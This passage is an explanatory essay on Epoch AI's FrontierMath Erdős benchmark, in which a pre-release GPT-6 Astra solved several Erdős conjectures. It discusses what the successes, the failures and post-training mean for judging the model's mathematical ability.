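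Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. The computing for these five solutions cost more than $220,000 across all attempts.

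| Problem | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1 |

(Astra also disproved problem 1 in the main run, but Epoch AI had initially charged it at another model's lower prices. At the correct prices the attempt cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the official score.)

The last column comes from an initial look at the proofs, and Adamczewski and Bloom caution that it is hard to say when two proofs are really different. Even so, the four successful attempts at problem 126 used three different arguments, which is surprisingly varied for a heavily tuned model. Pass@k would show only that the model had solved the problem.

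Some of the results were also unexpected. Problem 74 is whether an infinite graph can need infinitely many colours even if deleting very few edges from any finite part leaves a graph that needs only two. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such graphs exist no matter how strict the limit on deleted edges is. Astra proved that none exist if the limit is strict enough. So a model can still produce outputs that experts consider excellent after heavy post-training, and can reach some of them in more than one way.

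The failures are much harder to interpret. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, between two and five for each, and none succeeded. Together, these failures suggest that Astra's average success rate on these conjectures was below about 1.7% per attempt. The evidence for any one conjecture is far weaker, since three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. Each attempt also involves a search rather than a single sample, because the model can work for days, run code, correct its proof after errors from Lean and delegate tasks to copies of itself.

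Several of the conjectures that Astra failed to solve were solved soon afterward. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by October 29, many of them in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Astra's failures were therefore poor evidence that current AI methods could not find those proofs.

They also can't show whether post-training removed anything, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare Astra with its base model. The base model might have been able to produce a rare idea for one of the unsolved conjectures that Astra no longer can. But it would probably fail this benchmark anyway, because it hasn't learned to use tools, manage a budget or keep working on a proof for 15 hours. A more informative test would have the base model suggest many short proof ideas and Astra develop and formalise each one, with Astra's own suggestions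 as the control. If the base model's ideas led to proofs that Astra's didn't, post-training would have removed something valuable that Astra's benchmark score couldn't reveal.
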